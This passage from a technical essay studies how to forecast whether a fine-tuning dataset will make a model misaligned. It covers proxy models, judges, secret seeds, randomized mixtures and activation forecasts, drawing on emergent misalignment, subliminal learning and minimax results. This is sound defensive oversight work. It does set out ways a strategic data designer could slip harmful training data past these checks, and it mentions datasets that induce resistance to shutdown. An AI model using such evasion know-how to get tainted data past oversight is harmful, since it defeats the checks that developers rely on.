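Noise turns into a blind spot if the forecaster always uses the same seed. A dataset that would pass with 30% of seeds then passes either always or never, and a designer who knows the seed can run the same proxy to find out which. Using a fresh, secret seed for every forecast brings the miss rate back to 30%. Every configuration should do this, since it takes no extra compute. It can't lower the miss rate any further, because one fresh seed is on average as good as another.

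Differences between judges are more stable. Schreiber and Goldstein had Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini score the same 100 answers, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.60. When Claude Haiku scored the answers again, it gave 94% of them the same score, so the two judges disagree mostly because of consistent differences in how they score, not because of noise.

Such disagreements partly cancel out over a dataset, since a forecast averages many answers. When Ye and colleagues had two judges, Gemma 4 and Claude Opus 4.8, score the models trained on 9,119 datasets, the average scores correlated at 0.96. Yet 28% of the datasets that caused the behavior according to Gemma failed the test with Claude Opus, partly because that test also required at least three answers showing the behavior. A forecaster should therefore compare the two judges' verdicts as well as their scores.

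Test prompts matter more, because they determine which harms a forecast can detect. The best-known example is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model broadly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions chosen for their interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test prompts before fine-tuning could be used to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Some prompts seem to bring out misalignment more easily than others, so two forecasters with different prompts can reach different verdicts on the same data.

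Testing for several behaviors at once probably helps. Ye and colleagues tested the 540 retrained models for 18 behaviors. Among the datasets that again caused their intended behavior, 96% also caused at least one other, with an average of four others. A forecaster who fails to test for the main harm may therefore still notice one of the other behaviors the dataset causes. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) likewise finds that the effect on any single trait varies a lot, while clusters of related traits recur across models.

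### Family and size

Ye and colleagues found all 6,575 datasets of their main collection by training Qwen3-1.7B. They then trained five other models on each dataset: Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and Qwen models with 4, 8 and 14 billion. Of the datasets, 72% caused the intended behavior in all five models. More than 90% worked in the Llama models and 82% in the largest Qwen model, so on these data, changing the model family mattered less than greatly increasing the size. The share that worked in all five models also varied by behavior. It was 85% for datasets that made the model answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century and 55% for those that made it encourage drunk driving.

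These figures measure false alarms, but the forecaster also needs to measure misses. Ye and colleagues selected every dataset in the collection because it affects the small model. If the small model is the proxy and the 14-billion-parameter model is the target, the forecaster would unnecessarily reject the 18% of datasets whose effects don't carry over to the target. A miss would be a dataset that changes the large model but not the small one, and the collection excludes such datasets by design.

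Schreiber and Goldstein tested insecure code on 12 open models ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion) and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds. The correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 when they repeated the experiment with medical data. A pool of their smallest models would have accepted the insecure code every time, whichever family or seed the forecaster drew.

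Size doesn't fully explain the gap, since an earlier version of DeepSeek-V3.1 with the same 671 billion parameters, from before its training as an assistant, became misaligned with only one seed. The gap can also appear between much smaller models. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study of medical data in which a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters had a misalignment rate of about 42%, while one with 8 billion had a rate between 0 and 9%.

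These results can't be averaged with those of Ye and colleagues to conclude that small proxies are moderately reliable, because the datasets were chosen differently. Ye and colleagues looked for datasets that work in a small model and found that most also work in somewhat larger ones. Nobody chose insecure code for its effect on small models, and it mostly has none. A designer who wants to get past small proxies would look for datasets like insecure code.

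### Shared starting weights

In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model acquires a trait from data that seem unrelated to the trait. For example, a "teacher" model with a preference for pandas generates lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers acquires the same preference. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes that work as finding that the trait passed between models that started from the same weights but not between models with independent starting weights. The explanation was that training on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's if both started from the same weights.

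In a forecast, the target model is the student. If a teacher with the target's starting weights generated the data, a proxy that also starts from those weights will pick up the teacher's trait, but a proxy from another model family may not.

Later experiments found the rule to be less strict. Tang and colleagues trained small models from the Pythia and OLMo families on numbers written by teacher models that favored a particular animal, and varied what teacher and student had in common. They counted an effect only if the student was more likely to name that animal than every student in the control group was. In the table, "data order" means the order of the models' original training text. The first four rows are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters.

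| Teacher and student | Runs with an effect | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size (both Pythia) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

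Tang and colleagues conclude that shared starting weights aren't necessary for subliminal learning. That is right as a claim about what is possible, but a forecaster should care more about the difference between 97% and 14%. (Within the OLMo family the difference was smaller, 86% for the same model compared with 37% for models with different starting weights and training text.)

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the same gap in larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named the cat as its favorite animal in 57 to 80% of answers, depending on the settings, while a Llama student did so in a few percent. Before training, the Llama student had named the cat in none of 1,000 answers. Each setting was run with only one seed, though smaller runs with two seeds per student showed the same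 gap. A forecaster with a Llama proxy and 1,000 test answers would notice the change. With 80 answers, it would expect two or three to name the cat and might well attribute them to chance.

A more varied pool can therefore be a weaker one. Suppose the forecaster uses the test of Tang and colleagues to reject datasets, and the designer submits numbers from a teacher that shares the target's starting weights. A proxy with those weights misses the dataset 3% of the time, and a proxy with another architecture misses it 86% of the time. If the forecaster chooses with equal probability among one proxy of the first kind and three of the second, the miss rate is

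$$\frac{3\% + 3 \times 86\%}{4} \approx 65\%$$

Using the three extra proxies for variety has made the miss rate on this dataset about twenty times as high. Adding them to the pool would do no harm if the forecaster gave them a probability of zero, but a forecaster whose test collection contains no subliminal data would see no reason to do so.

Variety can also bring in configurations that are worse overall. Tang and colleagues found that some versions of a model transmit preferences well but acquire them poorly. A proxy built on such a version will tend to miss subliminal data whatever the trait, so it is unlikely to catch datasets that the other proxies miss.

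A small model can't share the weights of a large one, so it is hard to find a proxy that has the target's starting weights and takes little compute to train. The forecaster could instead train the target itself for a short time. Luo and colleagues do this to predict benchmark scores, and 95.1% of their predictions for 370 test runs were within 3 percentage points of the true score. But unwanted behavior may appear later in training than good performance does.

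### Learning rate and length of training

In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40, and the misalignment became measurable only after that. A forecaster who stopped training there would have predicted the model's coding well but missed the misalignment. Across the seven runs that led to misalignment, the last safe checkpoint fell between step 8 and step 36. Schreiber and Goldstein present this as good news for developers, who can stop early and keep most of the benefit, but it makes forecasting harder when the proxy stops early and the target trains to the end.

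The *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, can change a forecast even more. Wang, Wu and colleagues trained small models on 23 mixtures of pretraining data, ranked the mixtures by the results, and compared this ranking with one from a larger model whose settings they had tuned separately for each mixture. The rank correlation was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates and above 0.92 when they used rates below 0.0001. In one comparison of two mixtures, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed their order. Batch size and the other settings they tried mattered less.

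They explain the reversals with an approximation for a single training step. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\nabla\ell$ the gradient of the training loss, and $\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}$ and $H$ the gradient and curvature of the loss on separate validation text, the validation loss changes by about

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\,\eta\, \nabla\ell_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla\ell \;+\; \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, \nabla\ell^{\top} H\, \nabla\ell$$

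The first term measures how closely the update from the training data aligns with the direction that lowers validation loss. The second depends on curvature and grows with the square of the learning rate $\eta$. When $\eta$ is tiny, the first term determines which dataset looks better, and the resulting order tends to hold across model sizes. At ordinary learning rates, the second term can outweigh the first and reverse the order.

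Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore recommend training proxies with learning rates 10 to 100 times smaller than usual. This may be bad advice for behavior forecasts. Their experiments measured loss and benchmark scores, not unwanted behavior, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that a low learning rate can suppress misalignment. When they cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of its usual value, 76.5% of the misalignment from insecure code disappeared, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. A proxy trained at such a low rate would look mostly safe even if the target, trained at the usual rate, were not safe.

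A lower learning rate or a shorter run changes which datasets a forecaster misses mainly by making it miss more, because the proxy then shows less of a dataset's effect. There is little evidence that a low-rate proxy catches harmful datasets that a normal-rate proxy of the same model would miss. If it doesn't, varying the learning rate only produces stronger and weaker versions of one configuration, and the forecaster should generally prefer the version that matches the target's training.

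### Forecasts that skip the training

Wang, Xu and colleagues forecast behavior by shifting the untrained model's activations by $\alpha$ times the dataset's average. This activation forecast runs on the target model itself, so it avoids the problem of different starting weights. They tested it on four datasets with a hidden preference for an animal, a place or a politician. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favorite.

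| Favorite | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |

The method forecast the panda's rise well, predicting 12.4 points when the actual rise was 16.6. It predicted almost the same rise for Reagan, 12.6 points, but the actual rise was 89.0. A forecaster who rejects datasets with a predicted rise of more than 10 points would reject both. With a threshold of 15 points, the forecaster would accept both, including the one that made Reagan the model's favorite leader in nearly every answer. On another model, Qwen2.5-32B, the method predicted 23.2% for the panda, and the true figure was 63.4%. The forecasts give some information about the direction of a change but much less about its size.

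The New York forecast got the direction wrong. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also nearly eliminated the model's preference for New York, leaving it at 0.8%. The biased data left it at 3.4%, so compared with ordinary fine-tuning, they pushed the model slightly towards New York. The activation forecast starts from a model that has had no fine-tuning, so presumably it can't show the effects that fine-tuning has regardless of the data. A trained proxy can in principle avoid this problem, because the forecaster can train a second copy on ordinary data for comparison.

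The choice of $\alpha$ can determine whether the forecast misses a dataset. In one test with four examples from the Reagan dataset, the forecast was 15.6% for $\alpha = 1$, 17.6% for $\alpha = 2$ and 0% for $\alpha = 3$, because the largest shift made the model produce nonsense. The forecasts in the table use the best $\alpha$, which a forecaster would not know in advance. The data sample mattered much less. With $\alpha = 1$, samples of 4 to 256 examples all gave forecasts between 15.4% and 18.8%. This is partly because every example in the test carried the bias, and a sample from a mixed dataset could be less representative.

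The published results also don't establish the false alarm rate. For ordinary data, Wang, Xu and colleagues counted changes below a threshold as no change, so the forecasts appear as zeros. The threshold differed between models and tasks.

Despite these weaknesses, activation forecasts may be worth including in the pool. A keyword filter and a language model (GPT-4o) detected nothing in the same four datasets, so the activation forecast caught at least some data that both missed. It also takes less compute than training. On the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3, the panda forecast took 708 seconds of GPU time, about a tenth of the 7,371 seconds for the training run.

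*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers some theoretical support, arguing that subliminal training works by teaching the student a direction in its activations that corresponds to the trait. Part of this direction is specific to the model, which would explain why the effect is weaker in other models. In these experiments, traits that the researchers could not induce by shifting activations, such as a love of raccoons, didn't pass to the student either. Tang and colleagues found a similar link in their models, but they could no longer detect it after controlling for how strongly the teacher held the preference. Shifting activations may therefore work as a forecast even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model learns.

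### Do the misses coincide?

The best available evidence on overlapping misses comes from Ye and colleagues, whose three main auditors were all from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series. Each auditor read every dataset in the main collection and chose one of eight behaviors. For 20% of the datasets, none of the three chose the intended behavior.

Most datasets cause several behaviors, so an auditor can miss the intended behavior and still name one that the dataset caused. In the comparison with human researchers, Ye and colleagues counted any such answer as correct. By this standard, one frontier model was right in 86% of trials, compared with 63% for the researchers, but it named the intended behavior in only 57%. In most of the other trials counted as correct, it answered resistance to shutdown, which two thirds of these datasets happened to cause.

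The task was also easier than a real forecast because the auditors knew every dataset had some effect. Ye and colleagues tried a "none of the above" option but removed it because the auditors chose it too often. Auditors that had to accept or reject datasets might therefore accept many harmful ones.

The three auditors tended to miss the same datasets among the 540 in the extended collection. They gave 1,620 answers in total and failed to name the intended behavior in 1,030 of them, or 64%. If their misses had been unrelated, all three would have missed the same dataset at most 26% of the time (0.64 cubed), but they did so 44% of the time. Counting any real effect as correct lowers the average miss rate to about 46%. All three then missed the same dataset 28% of the time, compared with at most 10% if their misses had been unrelated.

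The three models are closely related, which may explain part of this overlap. But on the main collection, the most expensive auditor was the most accurate for some types of dataset, while one of the two cheaper ones did better on others. Auditors from different companies might overlap less, though Ye and colleagues didn't test this with their multiple-choice task.

Results on other models suggest that proxies are more likely to miss the datasets that readers also miss. Of the datasets whose intended behavior no auditor identified, 47% had no clear effect in at least one of the five additional models, compared with 16% of those whose behavior the auditors did identify. Weak signals in the data might explain both kinds of miss, since they are harder to read and less likely to carry over to another model. Whatever the reason, a forecaster can't treat a reader and a proxy as independent checks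 and multiply their miss rates.

These percentages are not payoffs in the game, because no one in these studies tried to get a dataset past a mixture of configurations. Ye and colleagues looked for datasets with unexpected effects. Even in their data, a strategic designer could do much better than the average miss rate suggests. A forecaster that picked one of the three auditors at random would miss 64% of the 540 datasets on average, going by the intended behavior alone. A designer with the same datasets and a record of the auditors' answers would submit one of the roughly 240 that all three had missed.

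## When a random choice of configuration lowers the soundness error

Randomizing helps when the datasets that get past one configuration tend not to get past another. In this invented example, the forecaster has two proxies, A and B, and the designer can produce two harmful datasets. Each entry is a miss rate.

| Forecaster's choice | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Soundness error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 90% | 10% | 90% |
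| Always B | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Fair coin | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| A with probability 3/7 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the forecaster uses A with probability $p$, dataset 1 passes with probability $0.9p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.7p$, and dataset 2 passes with probability $0.1p + 0.8(1-p) = 0.8 - 0.7p$. The forecaster again does best when these probabilities are equal, at $p = 3/7$. The soundness error is then 50%, compared with 80% for the best fixed choice.

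A forecaster could also reach 50% without any proxies by accepting half of all datasets at random, but it would then reject half of all harmless datasets. The mixture's false alarm rate, by contrast, is only a weighted average of the two proxies' rates.

*Extreme classification* (2026) describes a problem in which a classifier sees one example from each of two unknown distributions and must decide which of them produced a third. An adversary who knows the distributions and the classifier's rule, but not its random seed, chooses which distribution produces the third example. The paper shows that a fair coin toss is the only rule that is safe for every pair of distributions, so a secret seed guarantees no more than chance in this problem. To do better, a forecaster needs configurations that catch different datasets.

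### Shared blind spots set a floor

Suppose the designer finds a third dataset that each proxy misses 75% of the time, so that it passes 75% of the time whatever the mixture. Always using B has a soundness error of 80%, so randomizing now lowers the error by only 5 percentage points. If each proxy instead misses the third dataset 85% of the time, always using B and the best mixture both have a soundness error of 85%, so randomizing doesn't lower the error at all.

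A mixture's miss rate on a dataset is an average over the pool, so it can't be lower than the lowest miss rate of any configuration on that dataset. This places the best possible soundness error $S^*$ between two numbers that the forecaster can read off the table of miss rates:

$$\max_{d}\,\min_{k}\, e(k,d) \;\le\; S^* \;\le\; \min_{k}\,\max_{d}\, e(k,d)$$

The left-hand number is the worst shared blind spot, which is the highest value across datasets of the lowest miss rate that any configuration achieves on each. The right-hand number is the soundness error of the best fixed configuration. With two datasets, these numbers are 20% and 80%, and the mixture's soundness error is 50%, halfway between them. With the third dataset at 75%, the numbers are 75% and 80%, and the mixture's soundness error is 75%, equal to the lower one.

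The minimax theorem gives the lowest miss rate that a mixture of proxies can guarantee. Suppose the designer tosses a fair coin between datasets 1 and 2. Proxy A then misses the result (90% + 10%)/2 = 50% of the time, and proxy B misses it (20% + 80%)/2 = 50% of the time. Every mixture of A and B therefore also misses it 50% of the time, so at least one of the two datasets must pass at least that often. Using A with probability 3/7 is optimal because it keeps the miss rate at 50% for both datasets.

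Computer scientists call this argument *Yao's principle*, after Andrew Yao, who applied the minimax theorem to randomized algorithms in 1977. To show that every randomized procedure has at least a given error on its worst input, it is enough to find a random input on which every deterministic procedure has at least that error. The forecaster can therefore look for weights on the datasets in its test collection that give every single configuration a high error, instead of checking every possible mixture of configurations.

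Randomizing does not help exactly when some weighting of the datasets makes every configuration miss, on average, at least as often as the best fixed configuration does on its worst dataset. With two configurations, this means that there is a dataset that the better configuration misses most often and the other misses at least as often as the better one does.

With three or more configurations, the blind spot can be a random mix of datasets rather than a single one. Suppose A misses datasets 1 and 2 half the time each, B always misses dataset 1 and never dataset 2, and C does the reverse. Neither dataset gets past all three, because C always catches dataset 1 and B always catches dataset 2. But a designer who tosses a coin between the two datasets passes 50% of the time against each configuration, so no random choice among the three has a lower soundness error than always using A. A forecaster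 who looks only for single datasets that every configuration misses would overlook this kind of blind spot.

### The exact condition for two proxies

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when randomizing helps for image classifiers. An attacker can make small changes to a picture, and the defender classifies the changed picture with one of several classifiers, chosen at random. Each change either fools a given classifier or doesn't, with no partial misses.

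In forecasting, the picture corresponds to a behavior the designer wants the target model to have, and the possible changes correspond to the datasets that would cause it. The designer's goal is now fixed, but the designer can choose the dataset. Suppose there are ten equally likely target behaviors. The last three columns of this invented example show how many behaviors the designer gets past the forecaster on average.

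| Number of behaviors | Datasets available to the designer | Always A | Always B | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One dataset evades both proxies | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | Some evade A and some evade B, but none evades both | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | Some evade A, none evades B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | None evades either proxy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **10** | **Total** | **8** | **7** | **5.5** |

The proxies have errors of 80% and 70% on their own, and choosing between them by coin toss reduces the error to 55%. All the improvement comes from the four behaviors for which the designer has to guess which proxy the forecaster will use.

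Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that randomizing helps if and only if the share of such behaviors, $P$, is greater than the difference between the two errors, $\eta_A$ and $\eta_B$. The best mixture is then always a fair coin:

$$P > |\eta_A - \eta_B| \quad\Rightarrow\quad \eta_{\text{coin}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\eta_A + \eta_B - P\right)$$

Here $P$ is 40%, the difference is 10%, and the formula gives (80% + 70% − 40%)/2 = 55%. If the middle rows were swapped, with one behavior that makes the designer guess and four for which it can evade only A, the error would be 80% for A and 40% for B. The coin toss would still give 55%, so the forecaster would do better by always using B.

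The 55% is an average over behaviors. A designer who can also choose the behavior will pick one of the three for which a single dataset evades both proxies, and will pass every time. The soundness error over all the datasets in this example is therefore 100%, whether or not the forecaster flips a coin. The theorem is better suited to a forecaster who faces many designers with different goals than to one who faces a single designer with no preference among harms.

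The best mixing probability is 1/2 here and 3/7 in the example with two datasets. The table compares the errors in the two examples.

| Probability of using A | Two datasets, partial misses | Ten behaviors, all-or-nothing misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 70% |
| 3/7 | 50% | 57% |
| 1/2 | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 90% | 80% |

With all-or-nothing misses, a designer who has to guess prepares for whichever proxy the forecaster uses more often. The designer's chance of passing is then the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, which is lowest at one half. The behavior for which only A is vulnerable gives the forecaster a reason to use B more often, but the other four behaviors outweigh it. With partial misses, the designer switches datasets at the point where the two datasets' miss rates are equal. This point is 3/7 because B misses dataset 1 more often than A misses dataset 2, and A's worst miss rate is higher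 than B's.

For three classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that the forecaster needs to compare only a few mixtures: one classifier alone, two with equal probability, all three with equal probability, or one with probability 1/2 and the others with 1/4 each. They also prove that for $M$ classifiers with errors $\eta_1 \le \eta_2 \le \dots \le \eta_M$, no mixture has an error below the smallest of $\eta_1, \eta_2/2, \eta_3/3, \dots, \eta_M/M$. A mixture of two proxies with errors of 70% and 80% therefore has an error of at least 40%, however different their weaknesses are.

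This limit helps the forecaster decide whether to add a weak proxy. If the second proxy's error is more than twice the first's, mixing the two can't help. If one proxy has an error of 30% and the designer can always evade each of the others, the forecaster needs at least four proxies in total before any mixture can beat the first alone. The defence in *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) mixed two classifiers with probabilities of 90% and 10%, although an attacker could always fool the second. By Dbouk and Shanbhag's theorem, some other choice of probabilities must do at least as well. Other researchers later broke the defence.

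The main obstacle in practice is that $P$ tends to be small. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that changes which fool one image classifier usually fool others too. The overlap among Ye and colleagues' auditors suggests that forecasters may face the same problem.

### Larger pools and the matching penny gap

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, give an exact condition for pools of any size. Their attacker knows everything about the classifiers except which one the defender has drawn. They compare two quantities for each picture (or, in forecasting, each target behavior). One is the total probability of the configurations that the designer could evade if it knew the draw. The other is the highest total probability that it can evade with a single dataset. They call the difference the *matching penny gap*, after the game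 in which two players each show a side of a coin and one wins if the sides match. The mixture's error is then

$$\text{error of the mixture} = \text{average error of its members} - \text{average gap}$$

With ten behaviors and a fair coin, the gap is 100% − 50% = 50% for each of the four behaviors that make the designer guess, and zero for the others. The average gap is therefore 20%. The proxies' average error is 75%, so the mixture's error is again 75% − 20% = 55%. A mixture beats the best fixed configuration if the average gap is larger than the difference between its members' average error and the best configuration's error. Here the average gap is 20% and the difference is 75% − 70% = 5%.

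Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an extreme example in which an attacker can fool each of infinitely many classifiers, but never two with the same change. Each classifier alone has an error of 100%, while a random choice spread evenly over all of them has an error of zero. If ten forecasting configurations had this property, choosing evenly at random among them would lower the error to 10%.

At the other extreme, the classifiers' boundaries are parallel, so an attacker who can fool each of two classifiers can fool both with one change. The gap is then always zero, and randomizing never helps. A pool of one proxy with ten thresholds is an example, because any dataset that passes the strictest threshold also passes the others. Randomizing over the thresholds only makes the forecaster more lenient than always using the strictest one. The same probably applies to a pool that varies only the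 learning rate, if a low rate mostly weakens a dataset's effect.

### Making disguise not worth the cost

So far the designer could choose any of its datasets without effort. If disguising a dataset takes effort, randomizing can also help by making the disguise not worth it. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, study this in the game of Hardt and colleagues, where a Jury publishes a rule and applicants can change their attributes with some effort.

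In one of their examples, half the applicants have a feature value of 2 and are qualified, and half have a value of 1 and are not. Acceptance adds 1 to an applicant's payoff, and changing a 1 into a 2 subtracts 0.5. If the Jury accepts only applicants with a 2, everyone with a 1 changes it, so any fixed rule gets half the decisions wrong. If the Jury instead accepts everyone with a 2 and a random half of those with a 1, changing a 1 into a 2 raises the chance of acceptance by 50 percentage points. This adds 0.5 to the expected payoff, which only offsets the 0.5 lost by changing. Nobody has a reason to change, and the Jury gets 75% of its decisions right.

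In exchange, the Jury accepts half of the applicants it knows are unqualified. A forecaster that copied this rule would accept half of the datasets its own proxy flags, which is unacceptable if a single miss can do serious harm. Random acceptance might still make sense when the possible harm is minor.

Braverman and Garg also prove a more general result. They define a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus the effort that qualified applicants spend on changing their features. Under some simple conditions on this effort, one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to change anything, because the chance of acceptance never rises from one feature value to another by more than the effort of moving between them. They prove this only for a single feature, whereas a dataset has many.

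Such a rule requires commitment, because once all applicants show their true features, the Jury would make fewer mistakes by dropping the randomness and accepting only the qualified. Braverman and Garg show that the Jury is tempted to do this whenever a randomized rule is more accurate than every fixed one. They suggest making the observed features noisier instead, because it is easier to commit to not collecting information than to ignoring it once collected.

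A forecaster has less reason to break its commitment if it cares only about the soundness error than if it uses its mixture to steer the designer towards particular datasets. In the example with two datasets, if the designer picks between them by coin toss, each proxy misses 50% of the time, so the forecaster gains nothing by departing from the mixture.

In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) extend the comparison to features of any dimension and any family of classifiers. The best mixture is never worse than the best single classifier, because a mixture can give one classifier a probability of 100%. They prove that the best mixture is strictly better if the best single classifier still makes errors and there is another equally good classifier that applicants can't game with the same changes.

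Their proof assumes that a change that helps an applicant less also leaves the Jury with fewer errors. That seems right for a designer who only wants harmful data accepted, but it is less clear for qualified applicants, whom the Jury wants to accept. Their conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, since the coin toss helped in the ten-behavior example even though one proxy was better than the other.

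### Running every configuration instead

A forecaster with enough compute can run the whole pool and reject a dataset if any configuration flags it. A harmful dataset then passes only if every configuration misses it, so this rule is at least as likely to catch it as any random choice of a single configuration.

In the example with two datasets, suppose we run both proxies and their noise is independent. Dataset 1 gets past both proxies 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of the time and dataset 2 does so 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of the time, so the soundness error is 18%, compared with 50% for the best mixture. We can multiply the probabilities because the dataset is fixed and only the noise varies. Running both proxies even helps with the third dataset, which each proxy misses 85% of the time. With independent noise, it gets past both 72% of the time, whereas drawing one proxy at random did not help.

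Running every configuration and rejecting on any alarm produces more false alarms than choosing one configuration at random. If each of ten configurations rejects 5% of harmless datasets, a random choice also rejects 5%. Running all ten rejects 40% if the false alarms are independent and up to 50% if they never coincide. To keep the combined rate near 5%, the forecaster would have to make each configuration much less sensitive, and would then miss more harmful datasets.

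In the example with ten behaviors, suppose proxies A and B each reject 5% of harmless datasets, with no overlap. The forecaster can draw one proxy at random or run both and combine their verdicts.

| Rule | Harmful behaviors missed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Run both, reject if either raises an alarm | 30% | 10% |
| Fair coin, run one | 55% | 5% |
| Run both, reject only if both raise an alarm | 80% | 0% |

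The coin toss lies exactly halfway between the other two rules in both columns. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove more generally that the error of any mixture of accept/reject classifiers equals an average of the errors of fixed rules. Each of these rules runs every configuration, adds up the probabilities of those that accept, and accepts if the total is above some threshold. At least one of the rules must have an error no higher than the average, and so no higher than the mixture's.

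"As good" here refers to a total in which misses and false alarms each carry a fixed penalty. A forecaster with a strict limit of 5% on false alarms can't use the first rule in the table, even though it misses only 30%. Among the rules that meet the limit, the coin toss misses 55%, always using B misses 70%, and requiring two alarms misses 80%. Randomizing can therefore help even a forecaster with plenty of compute, although adjusting the proxies' thresholds might work better.

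The theorem appears to conflict with *Randomization matters*, in which Pinot and colleagues claim that for any deterministic classifier, some randomized one performs better. But their result assumes an adversary whose objective includes an extra term, such as a penalty for large changes. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues instead let the adversary make any change within a fixed limit without penalty.

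The theorem also covers only two verdicts. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) find in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* that randomization can be crucial when there are more than two classes. This result might be relevant to a forecaster with a third verdict, such as sending a dataset to a human reviewer.

Another of the 2023 results shows that no mixture of forecasters has a lower error than the best fixed member of the pool if, for any two forecasters in the pool, it also contains the one that accepts when both accept and the one that accepts when either does. Randomizing helps when the pool lacks these combined rules. It most likely lacks them because running several configurations takes too much compute.

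### Randomizing to save compute

The forecaster can also run several configurations without running them all. Suppose a pool has $K$ configurations, $r$ of which always catch a given dataset while the others always miss it. If the forecaster runs $s$ of them, chosen at random in secret, and rejects on any alarm, the dataset passes with probability

$$\binom{K-r}{s} \Big/ \binom{K}{s}$$

The table shows this for ten configurations, three of which catch the dataset. The false alarm rates assume 5% for each configuration and independence.

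| Configurations run | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 5% |
| 2 | 47% | 10% |
| 4 | 17% | 19% |
| 8 | 0% | 34% |

With four secret runs, the forecaster catches the dataset 83% of the time using 40% of the compute. If it always ran the same four configurations, a designer who knew which ones could look for a dataset that only the other six catch. Any such dataset would pass every time.

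These miss rates are soundness errors only if each harmful dataset the designer can produce has at least three configurations that catch it. If only one configuration catches a particular harmful dataset, four runs miss it 60% of the time. So to estimate the benefit of extra runs, a forecaster should find the harmful dataset in its test collection that the fewest configurations catch.

Dbouk and Shanbhag provide some evidence that drawing one network at random can work nearly as well as using a full ensemble. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, to resist attacks. They then compared drawing one of four networks with averaging the outputs of all four. The table shows the results for the smallest type of network.

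| Method | Correct under attack | Correct without attack | Compute per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 42.0% | 73.2% | 81 million operations |
| One of four, drawn at random | 46.4% | 76.0% | 81 million |
| All four, averaged | 46.3% | 77.0% | 324 million |

The random draw used a quarter of the compute and matched the full ensemble's accuracy under attack, but was slightly less accurate without an attack. Two larger types of network gave similar results. However, the full ensemble averaged its networks' outputs, which is a weaker defence than rejecting on any alarm, and Dbouk and Shanbhag trained the two sets of networks with different methods.

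The random draw also improved only slightly on the single network, reducing the error under attack from 58% to 54%. It could have reduced the error to about 15% if the other three networks had been equally good and no attack had fooled two at once. The reduction was smaller presumably because most attacks that fooled one network also fooled the others.

The compute saved by running fewer proxies matters more when the models being trained are small. If one dataset will train a very large model, ten small proxy runs add little to the total compute, so the forecaster should probably run them all and worry about false alarms. Automated researchers like the agents of Chen and colleagues train many small models, so ten proxy runs per dataset could easily take more compute than the research itself. Running one or two chosen at random would make more sense in that case.

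### Hiding and averaging

A forecaster can use random numbers to hide its choice from the designer or to average out noise. In the example with two datasets, where the forecaster hides its choice, learning the random numbers in advance raises the designer's chance of passing from 50% to 84%. If the forecaster instead takes a vote over hundreds of runs with different seeds, learning the seeds will usually help the designer very little.

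*Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) gives an example from a different field of why it helps to hide random choices from an adversary. An algorithm has to produce strings from a language that it knows only through examples. If the adversary fixes the order of the examples beforehand, a randomized algorithm can reach a density of about 63% in the language, which is higher than any deterministic algorithm can reach. The paper assumes such an adversary because one that saw each random choice could pick the best response to it.

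Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, show how to remove the secrecy from a vote. The defender draws $t$ random seeds once and from then on always takes the majority verdict of the same $t$ runs. In forecasting terms, suppose the designer has $N$ datasets and a single run with a random seed misses each of them with probability at most $\tfrac{1}{2} - \gamma$. Then with

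$$t = \frac{100}{\gamma^2}\,\log\frac{N}{\delta}$$

runs, the majority catches all $N$ datasets with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The forecaster can publish the seeds, because no dataset is left that would get past this particular vote.

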